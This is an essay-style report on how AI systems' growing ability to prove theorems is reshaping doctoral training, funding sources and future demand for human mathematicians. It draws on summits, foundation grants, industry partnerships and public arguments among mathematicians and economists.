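Twenty-four mathematicians met at Harvard on September 17 and 18 to discuss what a doctorate should now involve. They came mostly from leading research departments, including those at Princeton, Stanford, MIT and Berkeley, and heard from a panel of graduate students and postdocs. Harvard CMSA's *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI* (2026) presents their recommendations as a starting point for each department's own discussions.

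According to D'Agostino, the participants recommended that programmes train students to explain their work to other mathematicians and to the general public, and make refining this skill an official degree requirement. At present a student earns the degree mainly by proving something new. The requirement would give formal weight to the part of the job that AI has not obviously taken over, and give hiring committees something to assess besides theorems.

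In the MIT survey, more than half of the respondents said they would leave if their work came down to explaining machines' proofs. Many of them might still accept a degree that asks them to explain mathematics they have understood for themselves, since the respondents' most common reasons for choosing mathematics were understanding a field deeply and creating or appreciating beauty. Solving problems came third.

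Such training has to include work that a student can't hand to a model. In *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026), Glickenstein argues that AI puts pressure on the problem sets, qualifying examinations and dissertations that programmes use to teach and judge students, because students can use it to avoid work they don't want to do. He asks what programmes should assess now, and argues that the use of AI should meet the same standards as all serious mathematical work. By those standards, a student could use a model to find a proof but would have to be able to defend every step.

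Universities won't necessarily pay for better doctoral training. Dartmouth's doctoral students spend a term studying how people learn mathematics, then teach their own courses with a mentor's help. D'Agostino, who earned her doctorate there, argues that teaching is the skill that mathematics most needs to keep. The programme came closer than most to what the summit recommended, but Dartmouth stopped admitting students to it seven weeks after the summit.

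## Who funds mathematics and what they pay for

For most of history, hardly anybody earned a salary just for doing mathematics. *Math after AI*, published on Windows on Theory by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked at Harvard and OpenAI, describes how mathematicians and scientists supported themselves. Archimedes advised King Hiero II, the Abbasid caliphs supported al-Khwarizmi, and the Medici family supported Galileo. Medieval universities mostly taught. States began to pay for pure research only after royal academies and research universities appeared, from the seventeenth century onwards. Many people who did famous work had another income. Fermat practised law, Newton worked at the Royal Mint and Lavoisier collected taxes.

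The work that earned support also changed. In sixteenth-century Italy, mathematicians won posts by beating rivals in equation-solving contests, so they kept useful formulas secret, including the solution to the cubic equation. Proving theorems became the prized activity much later. Euclid and al-Khwarizmi are famous more for organising existing knowledge than for making new discoveries.

Today a university pays a mathematician's salary but mostly lets other mathematicians judge the work, and tenure further limits its control. This arrangement lasts only as long as the university doesn't ask what it is getting for its money, and one Dartmouth professor says administrators there have begun to ask.

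Barak points out that funding models have changed before and can change again. But court patronage and day jobs supported far fewer mathematicians than universities do now. Mathematics could survive a return to those older models even if most of today's mathematicians had to find other work.

### What a patron may be buying

Those who pay mathematicians usually get results, human understanding, trained people, teaching and prestige together. AI can now supply some of these without the others, so funders have to decide which they want.

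Some funders mainly want results. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has asked for proposals to use AI to "dramatically increase the rate of progress in mathematics". A funder with this aim has little reason to care whether a person or a machine finds the proof.

*Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) describes a project that shows the difference between getting a result and understanding it. In 2024 the student Sidharth Hariharan and the mathematician Maryna Viazovska began writing a Lean version of Viazovska's proof of the best way to pack spheres in eight dimensions. Volunteers joined them, and by early 2026 the group had done almost two years of planning and groundwork. Then they learned that a start-up, Math Inc., had secretly used its AI agent to finish the formal proof. Avigad calls the formal proof on its own "close to worthless", because nobody doubted the theorem.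 The volunteers wanted to understand the argument better and to build a library that others could use. The company later agreed to share credit and help improve the code. A patron who wanted understanding would have done better to pay the volunteers, though Math Inc. would have satisfied one who wanted a checked proof.

Patrons may also want a supply of trained people. The Simons Foundation (2025) wrote that it invests in mathematics, basic science and, "most importantly, mathematicians and scientists". One reason to invest in people is that nobody can tell in advance which research will turn out to be useful. Barak gives the example of number theory. G. H. Hardy wrote in 1940 that nobody had found a warlike purpose for it, and public-key cryptography now depends on it. Etingof and Gerovitch argue that the main task is to preserve people's ability to develop and understand mathematics, not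 to compete with machines at producing theorems. A patron who agrees has to keep funding people even if their theorems are no longer needed.

Universities pay mathematicians mostly to teach. Avigad says that they employ mathematicians partly because some students want a mathematics degree, but more because engineering, business and computer science departments need mathematics courses for their own students. He worries that students can already do the homework with AI, and that engineering departments may eventually decide they don't need the courses. New theorems proved by AI don't threaten those courses directly.

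AI companies value prestige, as princes did. In *Mathematics and the LLM*, a letter for the Notices of the American Mathematical Society, Gualtieri (2026) argues that these companies market their models partly to gain the prestige usually given to basic science. When a model proves a famous conjecture, the proof is good publicity for the model but does much less for a university whose professors had no part in it.

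One grant can have several of these aims. In the Simons Foundation's *Letter from the President* (2026), David Spergel writes that mathematics supports future technology, provides tools for understanding nature and enriches people's lives through its elegance. A machine-made proof could well be enough to support technology, but it is less clear that a proof nobody has read enriches people's lives.

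### How a fixed budget divides

Suppose a funder has a budget B, spends a share a of it on computing, and pays w a year for each researcher, including overheads. The number of researchers it can support is:

researchers = (1 − a) × B / w

If B is $1 million and w is $200,000 (both invented figures), the funder can support five researchers when it spends nothing on computing and 3.5 when it spends 30% of B on computing. The last column of the table shows how much each researcher would have to produce, compared with before, to keep total output the same.

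| Share spent on computing | Researchers | Output needed from each |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 3.5 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.00 |

A funder who wants theorems would gain by moving 30% of the budget from researchers to computing if AI made each remaining researcher more than 43% more productive, which seems a modest requirement after 2026. The same move would leave a funder who wants trained people with 30% fewer of them. In the simple price model, a fixed budget kept expert hours constant only because the model assumed AI was free.

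The funder could keep all five researchers by adding $300,000 for computing to the original $1 million. Whether researchers lose their jobs to AI therefore depends on whether funders add money for computing or take it from existing budgets.

Most mathematicians need far less than 30% of the budget for AI. The top ChatGPT plan costs $2,400 a year, about 1% of the assumed cost of a researcher. If the funder bought a subscription for everyone it supported, the $1 million would still pay for 4.94 researchers. AI's share becomes large only when funders pay for heavy computing or set up separate AI programmes and institutes. They have set up many of these programmes and institutes since 2025.

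### The $15 million from Simons, OpenAI and Anthropic

The largest programme to help mathematicians deal with the rapid rise of AI in their field is a partnership that the Simons Foundation (2026) announced on October 15, 2026, nine days after OpenAI posted its 722 manuscripts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) gives the main terms. The foundation, OpenAI and Anthropic together commit $15 million in money and resources. Mathematicians submit proposals, and the foundation decides which to support. The money pays for workshops, conferences and other activities in which researchers assess AI-assisted results and develop standards for reviewing them. OpenAI and Anthropic also give the researchers access to their models and computing, some of which may go to other basic sciences.

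OpenAI is contributing $5 million, plus models and computing. Anthropic's $5 million includes money, computing and access to Claude, according to 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷* (2026). That leaves $5 million of the $15 million total for the foundation to contribute, so AI companies are supplying about two-thirds. The cash total is probably less than $15 million, since Anthropic's share includes computing, which a company can count at its own list price.

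In September, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about joining an external advisory board. They instead set up an independent body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. The members are unpaid, according to AGMAI's website. 凤凰网 reports that at the end of September the group told AI companies to contribute money and resources so that people could understand the results, and suggested summer schools and long-term research groups on the most complicated proofs.

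OpenAI's manuscripts contain 372 groups of related results to understand. Justin Solomon, an associate dean at MIT, said on a podcast that he gave up on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof within the first few pages. If the whole $15 million were split evenly among the 372 groups, each would get about $40,000, enough to pay a researcher for ten weeks at the hypothetical $200,000 a year. That might be enough to understand one difficult paper and explain it to others, but it would leave nothing for results that OpenAI or others publish later.

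The programme also pays for workshops where people read and discuss, which are valuable to those who already have a salary but don't give anybody a job. At the Dartmouth professor's estimate of $500,000 per doctorate, $15 million would train 30 mathematicians.

### Grants for tools, institutes and early-career posts

Few foundations supported pure mathematics before AI. Inside Philanthropy's 2022 article *Funding for Mathematics Research is Scarce* names the Simons Foundation and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation among the exceptions. Mathematicians need little equipment, so most of the money bought them time. Simons gave travel grants of only a couple of thousand dollars. It has also helped the American Mathematical Society support research by professors at colleges that mainly teach undergraduates.

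Newer programmes emphasise AI. Four days after the $15 million announcement, the Simons Foundation invited applications, due December 1, for its *Targeted Grants to Math+AI Institutes* (2026). It already had a separate programme of grants to institutes. The new grants are extra support for mathematics if the foundation keeps the older programme at its old size, but if it shrinks that programme, they are partly money moved from it.

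Simons also funds AI in science more broadly. In September it offered grants for projects connected with New York State's Empire AI consortium (Simons Foundation, *Funding Opportunity Available for Empire AI Projects*, 2026). In November it announced a $70 million philanthropic effort to create more than 120 early-career research positions in the state (Simons Foundation, *New $70M Philanthropic Effort Creates 120 Research Positions Across New York*, 2026). That is at most about $580,000 per position, which would cover several years of a young researcher's salary. The effort supports AI-enabled scientific discovery in general, so mathematicians may get only a few positions. Still, this is the best example so far of AI leading a patron to pay for more young researchers.

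The AI for Math Fund pays mathematicians to build AI tools. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that designs funds for donors, set it up with money from the trading firm XTX Markets. The fund began with a commitment of $9.2 million, and its first grants gave 29 teams $18 million, according to Georgia Tech's *Anton Leykin Awarded AI for Math Fund Grant*. The average grant was therefore about $620,000. Leykin is connecting Lean with Macaulay2, a program for algebra, so that each can use the other's capabilities. MIT News reports that another team, including Andrew Sutherland, will use its grant to improve automated theorem proving.

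Grants like these are hard to classify in the budget formula. They count as AI spending, but much of the money pays people who know a lot of mathematics, so they raise demand for mathematicians in the short run. If the tools work, they may later reduce demand for other mathematicians.

### Public money

In autumn 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF) opened the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University to help mathematicians use proof checkers and AI. Avigad, who directs the institute, writes that the budgets of all its sister institutes were being cut at the time, but he gives no amounts.

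Carnegie Mellon's new institute for AI-driven mathematics is a three-year pilot and one of six mathematics institutes that the NSF supports, with extra money from Simons, according to CPS-VO's *New NSF-Funded Institute at Carnegie Mellon to Advance AI-Driven Mathematical Discovery*. Insight Into Academia's *New AI-Focused Mathematics Institute Launches at Carnegie Mellon with NSF Backing* says the institute will also work on scientific, economic and security problems.

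A new institute can make public funding for mathematics seem to be growing when the total is falling. Suppose, with invented figures, that five older institutes each had $5 million and each lost a fifth of it, while a new AI institute received $3 million. The government would announce $3 million in new funding, but total funding would have fallen from $25 million to $23 million, and AI's share would have risen from zero to 13%. Without the actual budgets, we can't tell how much of the new institute's money would otherwise have gone to the others.

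The older institutes are taking up AI as well. *The NSF Mathematics Institutes* (Roberts, 2026) describes a week-long workshop in October 2025, run by the new institute and a much older one in Berkeley, where mathematicians worked on formalizing partial differential equations in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Some of the money for AI therefore reaches mathematicians who already worked on these equations and have only changed their methods.

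Mathematicians have also tried to get a share of government AI budgets. In *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence with Mathematics* (2024), the American Mathematical Society told Congress that the theoretical basis of AI lies in mathematics. In Canada, where the government has a multi-billion-dollar AI strategy, the heads of the country's five mathematics institutes made a similar case in *The Missing Pillar* (Yilmaz, Needell and colleagues, September 2026).

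This argument works less well if officials think AI can do its own mathematics. Helmut Hofer, an emeritus professor at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, makes this point in *Who Will Lead Mathematical AI?* (Hofer, 2026), a post about the Genesis Mission, an AI programme of the US Department of Energy. Notes from a National Academies meeting record that Japan joined "on condition that AI for math be included as a priority area", which Hofer takes to mean that mathematics would otherwise have been left out. He speculates that officials may see no need to involve mathematicians in setting the direction if they expect AI to do the mathematics, and that what officials believe matters more than whether they are right. He offers one episode and no budget figures, but the mechanism is plausible because officials can cut a budget long before anybody knows whether AI has replaced the people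 it paid for.

### AI companies as employers and donors

AI companies also pay mathematicians directly. In July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto won a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, and announced he was leaving to work on AI safety at OpenAI. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* quotes a machine learning professor who compared the move to "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager".

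The joke is about wasted talent, but the move also shows that a company may want a mathematician for something other than new theorems. It adds a job for mathematicians only if Toronto replaces Tsimerman. Otherwise the total stays the same, and there is one fewer professor to teach students and supervise doctorates. Similarly, a company that hires only the most famous mathematicians does little for new PhDs unless universities fill the vacated posts.

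In October 2025, Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and Google's charity, Google.org, started an initiative on AI for mathematics with Imperial College London, the Institute for Advanced Study, the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques (IHES) near Paris, the Simons Institute in Berkeley and the Tata Institute in India (Mindplex's *Google DeepMind launches AI for math initiative* (2025)). The partners receive funding and access to Google's best mathematical systems, according to Digital Watch's *Top institutes team up with Google DeepMind to spearhead AI-assisted mathematics*.

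Other gifts provide only access to AI. Anthropic gave the University of Toronto $1 million in credits for using Claude through its programming interface, for research in all fields (University of Toronto Data Sciences Institute's *DSI to lead initiative awarding $1M in Anthropic Claude AI credits*). Credits can't pay stipends directly, but they free up money for them if the university would otherwise have bought the computing itself. If it would have done without, the gift changes how people work but not how many of them the university can pay.

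### New money or moved money

The $10 million or so from OpenAI and Anthropic looks mostly new, since neither company has a long history of funding other people's mathematics. The money from XTX Markets is probably new too. It is harder to tell whether the Simons Foundation's share is new, because the foundation could have spent it on fellowships. The NSF's figures would matter most, and the known ones are discouraging because the institute for AI grew while the others shrank.

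Funding can also shift between subjects while going to the same people. The Leiden Declaration, a June 2026 statement by mathematicians about AI, described how hard researchers find it to attract new funding while interest in AI soars, according to Futurism. A geometer who adds a section on AI to her grant proposal may keep her job, but she will do somewhat less geometry, and a count of mathematicians would not show this change.

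Most of the company-backed support pays for events, tools and computing over a few years. The money that universities have withdrawn was a longer commitment, since a doctoral place commits a university for about five years and a tenured post for decades. The Boston Review essay counted 200 PhDs as lost in 2026. Replacing them would cost about $100 million at the Dartmouth professor's estimate, nearly seven times the $15 million programme.

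The economist Tyler Cowen has forecast that funding for mathematics will rise. Young mathematicians will benefit from any increase only if enough of it goes to salaries and stipends. After mathematicians met at Harvard in October, Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommended that universities and funding agencies prioritize the training, funding and empowerment of students and early-career mathematicians.

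### Depending on AI companies

Some mathematicians think that money from AI companies does harm even when it adds to existing funding. Gualtieri writes that large companies and venture capitalists use funding to bring mathematicians under their influence for private gain, and that the companies seem to want to privatise scientific research. He recalls that Alexander Grothendieck, one of the most important mathematicians of the twentieth century, resigned from IHES in 1970 after he found that 5% of its operating money came from the French defence ministry. IHES is now one of Google DeepMind's five partners.

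Researchers who rely on a company's money may hesitate to criticise it, or may choose problems that suit its models. They may also come to depend on a tool whose workings they can't inspect, since companies keep some of their methods private for commercial reasons (Sloman, 2026, *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*). The company can also stop paying. Gualtieri would still accept partnerships based in universities, or consulting work if any confidentiality agreement expires.

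The Association for Human Mathematics went further after OpenAI's October release, calling it "a demonstration of power" and urging mathematicians to stop working with the company (*Statements*, 2026). Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) presented the pledge as a response to this kind of criticism. Stenlund's *OpenAI försöker blidka arga matematiker* (2026) also links the pledge to an earlier dispute, in which two mathematicians asked whether OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work had drawn on their own. OpenAI denied having seen their work.

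The funders reply that the companies provide resources but mathematicians stay in charge. The Simons Foundation, not OpenAI or Anthropic, chooses the proposals, and 凤凰网 reports that Spergel insists that the mathematical community must lead the discussions. OpenAI says it wants to turn AI's progress into deeper human understanding. Having a foundation choose the proposals protects individual grants, because a company can't easily reward a friendly mathematician or punish a critic. But the programme's size and renewal still depend on what the companies want.

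The advisory group shows that mathematicians can stay independent, but that this may achieve little. Four of its nine members work at institutes that are partners in Google's initiative, but this doesn't seem to have made them timid. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, opens by asking AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. A week later OpenAI released its manuscripts, which such a model had produced. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* said that the company had consulted the group and drawn on its recommendations. The Association for Human Mathematics accused OpenAI of claiming the group's authority while ignoring its main request.

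Two weeks before the release, Hairer (2026) wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the companies could ignore the group's advice and would probably use it for publicity. He joined anyway because he thought mathematicians who refused to explain how to publish results properly could hardly complain when companies did it badly. One reader replied that companies that cared about academic standards could have hired mathematicians to teach them, and that mathematicians would do better to organise themselves.

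Refusing the $15 million would not stop companies from publishing proofs, and mathematicians who wanted to know what was in them would have to read them in their own time. A company's proof is also worth more to it once respected people have understood it and said that it matters. It therefore makes sense to treat at least part of the money as payment for a service rather than a gift, and mathematicians could reasonably ask for more.

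The case for caution is stronger when people's livelihoods depend on the funding. The Harvard report calls for partnerships with industry to focus on people, particularly trainees. If a company stops paying for a workshop, the organisers can cancel it, but a doctoral student needs about five years of support. A university using company money for doctoral places would be safest if it received all five years' funding before admitting anyone.

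## Arguments over the future demand for human mathematicians

Most figures on jobs and admissions in mathematics predate AI's major results, so arguments about future demand have to rest on what universities, companies and foundations are likely to want. Most people who have argued publicly about this accept that AI will soon prove theorems better than people can, but they disagree about whether these institutions will still pay human mathematicians, and for what.

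### A profession that pays for theorems

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, uses his own career to argue that mathematics gives too much credit for proving theorems relative to introducing definitions. His most original paper introduced new definitions in a small branch of algebra. He never submitted it to a journal, although others have cited it dozens of times and a 700-page book adopted its terminology. The paper that made his name used one of those definitions to prove a well-known conjecture. He calls the David who got credit for the proof a "social parasite" of the David who wrote the definitions.

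According to Bessis, this arrangement lasted because proving a big conjecture almost always took a new concept, so committees that rewarded the theorem got the concept too. AI can now prove the theorem without producing a concept that anyone else can use. He wrote soon after the First Proof challenge of February 2026, when the models' solutions were often unreadable and only one came with a credible formal proof. That part of his essay is out of date, since models now routinely write formal proofs, but the gap he describes between proving theorems and producing usable concepts has widened.

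His argument implies fewer jobs only if universities continue to pay only for theorems. It also gives optimists a reason for caution, because the usefulness of work doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay for it. His definitions were useful to other mathematicians for years but did little for his career.

Gutiérrez (2026), in *A critique of the mathematical economy*, thinks the comparison between theorems and money is limited, since mathematicians give their results away and no two results are interchangeable. He distinguishes the value a result gets from the work it took from the value it gains when later papers use it. By this reasoning, a theorem that a model proves in an hour does little for anyone's career but can be just as useful to other mathematicians. That seems right for research, but Gutiérrez deliberately leaves out teaching, which is what most mathematicians' employers mainly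 pay for.

### Litt's worst case

In *The End of Mathematics*, Daniel Litt (2026) of the University of Toronto considers what might happen if the rewards stay as they are. OpenAI had asked him to describe a future that everyone would like to avoid, for its August 2026 summit on the future of mathematics. Litt assumes that AI becomes better than people at all of mathematics, and in his story mathematical progress stalls anyway. He says the story is not a prediction.

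The story starts with real events. The number of combinatorics papers posted each week had risen sharply, while both questions and answers had declined on MathOverflow, a website where researchers help each other. Three groups had produced very similar proofs of the same conjecture in probability almost simultaneously, and at least two of them had used AI. In the story's 2027, the best way to build a career is to ask a model to pick problems, solve them and check the work, which Litt calls playing the slot machine for conjectures. One person can post several short papers a day. Hardly anyone reads them, and sometimes even the author doesn't. Talking about unfinished work becomes risky, because a listener can use a model to finish it first.

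One talk described a scenario in which, by 2028, software can cheaply turn ordinary proofs into formal ones, and mathematicians find and repair many old errors. The formal proofs sometimes differ from the text they came from, so mathematicians can trust the statements in the literature more than the ideas. From 2029, models also build theories and make conjectures, and it isn't clear who is training the next generation of mathematicians. There would then be little incentive to keep human experts, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's (2026) summary of the talk.

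Litt thinks this extreme outcome is unlikely, but writes in *A beginning for mathematics* (2026) that it is plausibly the default if academic mathematics doesn't adapt.

Superhuman AI would produce the worst case only if hiring committees also kept counting papers after paper counts had stopped indicating merit. No one on those committees wants that, but it could happen gradually. Suppose a postdoc applies to 50 departments, and five of them have announced that they will reward good explanation. She will still spend her time generating papers with AI, because the other 45 count papers. Each department can therefore tell itself that changing its own rules would make no difference to how young mathematicians spend their time.

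Amit Harlev (2026), a doctoral student at Cornell, asks departments in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* to act anyway by rewriting job listings in the current hiring round, naming the activities they expect to stay valuable, and then giving those activities real weight. This would take a department very little effort, so the number that do it this winter will be a fair test of Litt's optimism.

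### A useful machine

Fernando Borretti's case is bleaker because it doesn't depend on universities making a mistake. *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, written the day after OpenAI announced ten new results in August, argues that AI will take each of the jobs people say will remain. Borretti expects AI to choose problems with better taste than people, teach better than they do, and decide which results belong in the standard body of knowledge. People who hope to study AI's mathematics, Borretti argues, will be unable to reach its frontier in a lifetime.

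He also says that nobody will need to understand the results, because AI will use the new mathematics to do science and the new science to do engineering. He predicts that firms that insist on having a person understand each step will lose to firms that don't.

This argument is hard to fault for companies, if AI really does become better at everything on his list. In the models economists use, this is the case where no human task is left, and demand for expert hours falls to zero however much mathematics people want. But competition between firms doesn't reach most mathematicians directly. Only about a third of Americans with a doctorate in mathematics itself work in business, and no university has lost its students because a rival could prove theorems more cheaply. Universities could still lose research funding, but that would be up to legislatures and donors.

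Borretti thinks the best objection to his own view is that models may improve more slowly at work that depends on intuition than at work a computer can check. Taste in choosing problems may depend on intuition. He doubts the objection will hold for long, given the money and talent going into overcoming this weakness, and admits that he stated everything as certain only to keep the essay simple.

### What chess can tell mathematicians

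One reason for hope about the future of human mathematicians is that people still play chess, though computers have been better at it for about twenty years. Borretti takes this comparison more seriously than the other reasons for hope, but he rejects it because chess is self-contained. Nobody needs a better chess engine to design a drug, whereas a better machine for mathematics is useful to science and industry and could replace the mathematicians who work for them.

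*Lessons from Chess* (Leykekhman, 2026) recounts that people declared chess dead after Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, as they had in the 1920s. Chess is now more popular than ever. Millions play online each day, and any cheap program can explain positions that once only grandmasters understood. Hikaru Nakamura, a top player, has 3.7 million followers on YouTube. Yet hardly anyone outside the chess world and the players' home countries of India and Uzbekistan is following the current world championship.

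This is good news for chess as an activity, but it is much weaker evidence about jobs, because chess players earn their living from tournaments, streaming and lessons, and streaming in particular rewards a few stars. If mathematics went the same way, millions of people might enjoy it while the number of salaried researchers fell sharply. An essay in Boston Review recalls that Pierre Deligne, one of the great living mathematicians, decided on his career when he learned that one could earn a living "by playing". The history of chess suggests that people would keep doing mathematics for pleasure, but it gives little evidence about whether they could still earn a living from it.

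Mathematicians have one advantage over chess players, since engineering students have to take calculus and nobody has to take chess. They also have two disadvantages. The first is that chess players had time to adjust. Mikhail Botvinnik, a world champion who worked on chess programs, expected the programs to reach master level by 1975, but they took more than a decade longer. The second is that occasional success is worth more in mathematics. Leykekhman quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who observed that one lapse can lose a chess game, whereas in mathematics only a person's best moments count. This favors machines, and OpenAI's model could fail on about ten problems out of eleven in October and still transform the field.

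IBM dismantled Deep Blue after its chess match with Garry Kasparov and moved on to other projects. Leykekhman expects technology companies to leave mathematics just as quickly, which is a reason not to build a career on their current interest.

### The people called computers

Until the middle of the twentieth century, computers were people whom observatories, armies and aircraft researchers employed to calculate tables by hand. Electronic machines took over the work within a few decades and the occupation disappeared, although some human computers became programmers. *The future of the human mathematician* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Carl Friedrich Gauss, one of the greatest mathematicians in history, calculated tables of primes by hand, and that a machine can now list primes into the trillions in minutes.

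Demand for mathematicians did not fall when demand for human computers did. American universities awarded 160 doctorates in mathematics and statistics in 1949–50 and about 2,000 in 2019–20, according to Leykekhman. Leykekhman attributes much of the growth to heavy government spending on science during the Cold War, so it may not show that automating routine work creates more work for the people who pose the questions. Without that spending, there might have been far fewer mathematicians, even with arithmetic automated.

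The comparison with human computers also breaks down because AI could take over more of the work. Electronic computers did the calculations that mathematicians specified, and could not decide which were worth doing. A model that picks a conjecture, proves it and writes the paper is doing the higher-level work that displaced workers were supposed to move into. On the other hand, the people who employed human computers wanted only numbers, so they had no reason to keep anyone once a machine supplied them. A university that employs a mathematician also needs someone to teach.

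### The Fields medallists' letter

On September 11, 2026, soon after AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, Terence Tao (2026) announced *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a joint declaration by 25 Fields Medalists, including himself. More than 7,000 people signed it within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026).

Twenty-five Fields medallists accept that AI can solve important open problems, according to 第一财经's Chinese-language report *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026). They object that AI companies use these problems as a benchmark, not as landmarks the way mathematicians do. Solving a famous problem usually gives other mathematicians a new method, which years or decades of talks and simplification make teachable to students. The medallists call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and fear that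 mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. They also say that companies announce results too fast to write them up properly or credit earlier work.

Two of their points bear on jobs. They argue that mathematicians still have to develop an idea produced by AI and connect it to the rest of the subject, so the work isn't finished when the proof arrives. They also say that teachers set problems mainly to develop the abilities that research requires, and a student who gets the answer from a model doesn't develop those abilities. The second point is well supported, and Anthropic's experiment with junior programmers found the same thing on a small scale. The first is true today, but Borretti would say it describes a stage AI will soon pass.

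In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026), himself a Fields medallist, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis and that people learn from problems they fail to solve. As a boy he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and discovered difference sequences along the way, which helped him years later. But he thinks mathematicians lie on a spectrum, from those who solve problems in order to understand to those who try to understand in order to solve problems. Gowers is near the second end and didn't want to tell a large part of the profession that its temperament was wrong. If he is right about the spectrum, AI threatens the two groups differently, because people who love understanding can enjoy reading a machine's proof, while people who love being the first to solve a problem lose their main reason for doing the job.

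Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that the objections "will not age well". He argued that what counts as understanding has changed before, and that the classification of finite simple groups already fills thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. He doesn't see it as a defect that interpreting an AI system's output may take a whole community of mathematicians. That is a hopeful prospect for mathematicians' jobs, provided that somebody pays for the interpretation.

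András Juhász of Oxford had a different complaint. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he said that he fears for his job too, but that many recent statements confuse that fear with the aims of research. He thinks mathematicians should protect people's ability to understand the subject, but shouldn't keep problems unsolved to preserve a familiar way of working. The distinction matters to funders, who may care a great deal about understanding and not at all about whether current postdocs keep their jobs.

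### Cowen on money and status

The most optimistic reply, Tyler Cowen's *The mathematicians rebel against AI* (2026), came a day after the letter. Cowen rejects the medallists' claim that the people who control the technology will largely determine whether it helps or harms mathematics. He thinks it depends more on how well mathematicians adapt. In his view, nothing stops them from giving status, pay and promotion to people who fill in the gaps in understanding after an AI has proved a theorem. He also expects funding and interest to rise considerably, at least in the medium term, because mathematics suddenly matters more. He applies the same standard to himself, since he expects AI to write better columns than he does.

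Cowen is right that mathematicians control most of the status in their field. They run the journals and prizes, and their votes largely decide who gets tenure, but they control much less of the money. A department can choose the best explainer for a post, but a dean decides whether the post exists. Dartmouth's mathematicians learned about their admissions pause only after the college had decided on it.

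His forecast about funding has partly come true. AI companies and foundations announced new money within weeks, though most of it pays for events, tools and computing rather than jobs. Public interest in mathematics has also risen, and Leykekhman notes that podcasts that used to invite political commentators now invite mathematicians. But someone who is impressed by the Riemann proof and decides that mathematics deserves more money may give it all to Anthropic instead of funding mathematicians.

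### Campante's newspaper experiment

Filipe Campante, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks AI makes experts more valuable because laymen can't tell its good work from its bad work. His *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less* (2026) draws on an experiment he ran with three co-authors and the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung.

One group of Süddeutsche Zeitung readers tried to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones. A control group saw only real pictures and had to say where they came from, with no mention of AI. The first group became more worried about misinformation and reported less trust in many news sources, including the Süddeutsche Zeitung. But they visited its site more often afterwards and were more likely to keep their subscriptions.

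Campante's explanation is that a source's value depends on how much better off the reader is with it than without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader can tell true stories from false ones 90% of the time alone and 95% of the time with the newspaper. Fakes then get better, and the figures fall to 60% and 80%. The newspaper is less reliable than before, but it now adds 20 points instead of 5. If the fakes fooled journalists almost as often as readers, and the figures fell to 60% and 62% instead, the newspaper would add only 2 points and be worth less than before.

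The experiment is good evidence about news, particularly because it recorded what readers did as well as what they said. Campante extends the argument to mathematics on the grounds that AI now produces proofs that look expert and that only experts can judge. When he wrote on October 28, he could point to Tao's difficulty in understanding OpenAI's proof of the Navier–Stokes result.

Three weeks later Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis arrived as 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day. A layman who only wants to know whether the theorem is true no longer needs Tao. In the example's terms, a free program now raises the reader's confidence to nearly 100%, so an expert can add almost nothing. Litt sees no reason why models couldn't also check that the formal statement matches the theorem.

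Campante's argument still holds for proofs without such a certificate. More than half of the papers OpenAI posted in October came without checkable code. As formal proofs become easier to produce, this source of demand should shrink. His fallback argument is that if people only care whether something works, they will need experts to test it. That is reasonable, but drug trials and bridge tests employ statisticians and engineers, and very few pure mathematicians, such as topologists.

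The experiment's subjects already read the Süddeutsche Zeitung, so the result shows people returning to a source they knew. If the same thing happened in mathematics, the extra demand would go to people like Tao, and a new PhD with no reputation might see none of it.

### Who pays for understanding

It took a day to become certain of the Riemann hypothesis, but understanding the proof will take much longer. At ten seconds a line and 2,000 hours a year, a person would need almost 24 years to read its 17 million lines once. Reading every line is not the same as grasping the idea, but it gives a sense of scale. Michael Rubinstein (November 2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed a version of only 76,000 lines, posted five days after the first. Reading that version at the same speed would take just over five weeks. Shortening a proof by a factor of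 more than 200 was supposed to be part of human explainers' work. If models can do it in days, explainers will be left with the hardest part of the job.

Understanding is scarce, but it earns money only if somebody will pay for it. Suppose a clear account of a proof would be worth $300 to each of 1,000 mathematicians, or $300,000 in all, and would take one researcher a year at a cost of $200,000. The account is worth writing, but no single reader would pay $200,000 for it, and once it is online nobody has to pay at all. Economists call this a public good. In the past, researchers wrote such accounts because they had to explain a proof to get credit for the theorem. When a model finds the proof, the person who explains it doesn't get that credit.

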